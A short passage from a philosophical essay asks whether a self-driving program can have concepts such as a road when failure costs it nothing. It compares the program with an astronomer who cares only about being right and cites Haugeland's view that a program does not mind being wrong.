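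A better reason for doubt is that nothing seems to go badly for the program when it fails. An animal that misjudges the ice may drown, but if the car goes through the ice, its owner bears the loss and a copy of the program still runs elsewhere. Yet people have many concepts of things that can neither help nor harm them. An astronomer's safety and comfort don't depend on whether a distant galaxy is spiral or elliptical, and she may care only because she wants to get it right. If wanting to get it right is enough for the concept of a galaxy, it should be enough for the concept of a road, even without a body that can drown. A program can be trained to check and correct its answers, but Haugeland would say that it still doesn't mind being wrong.
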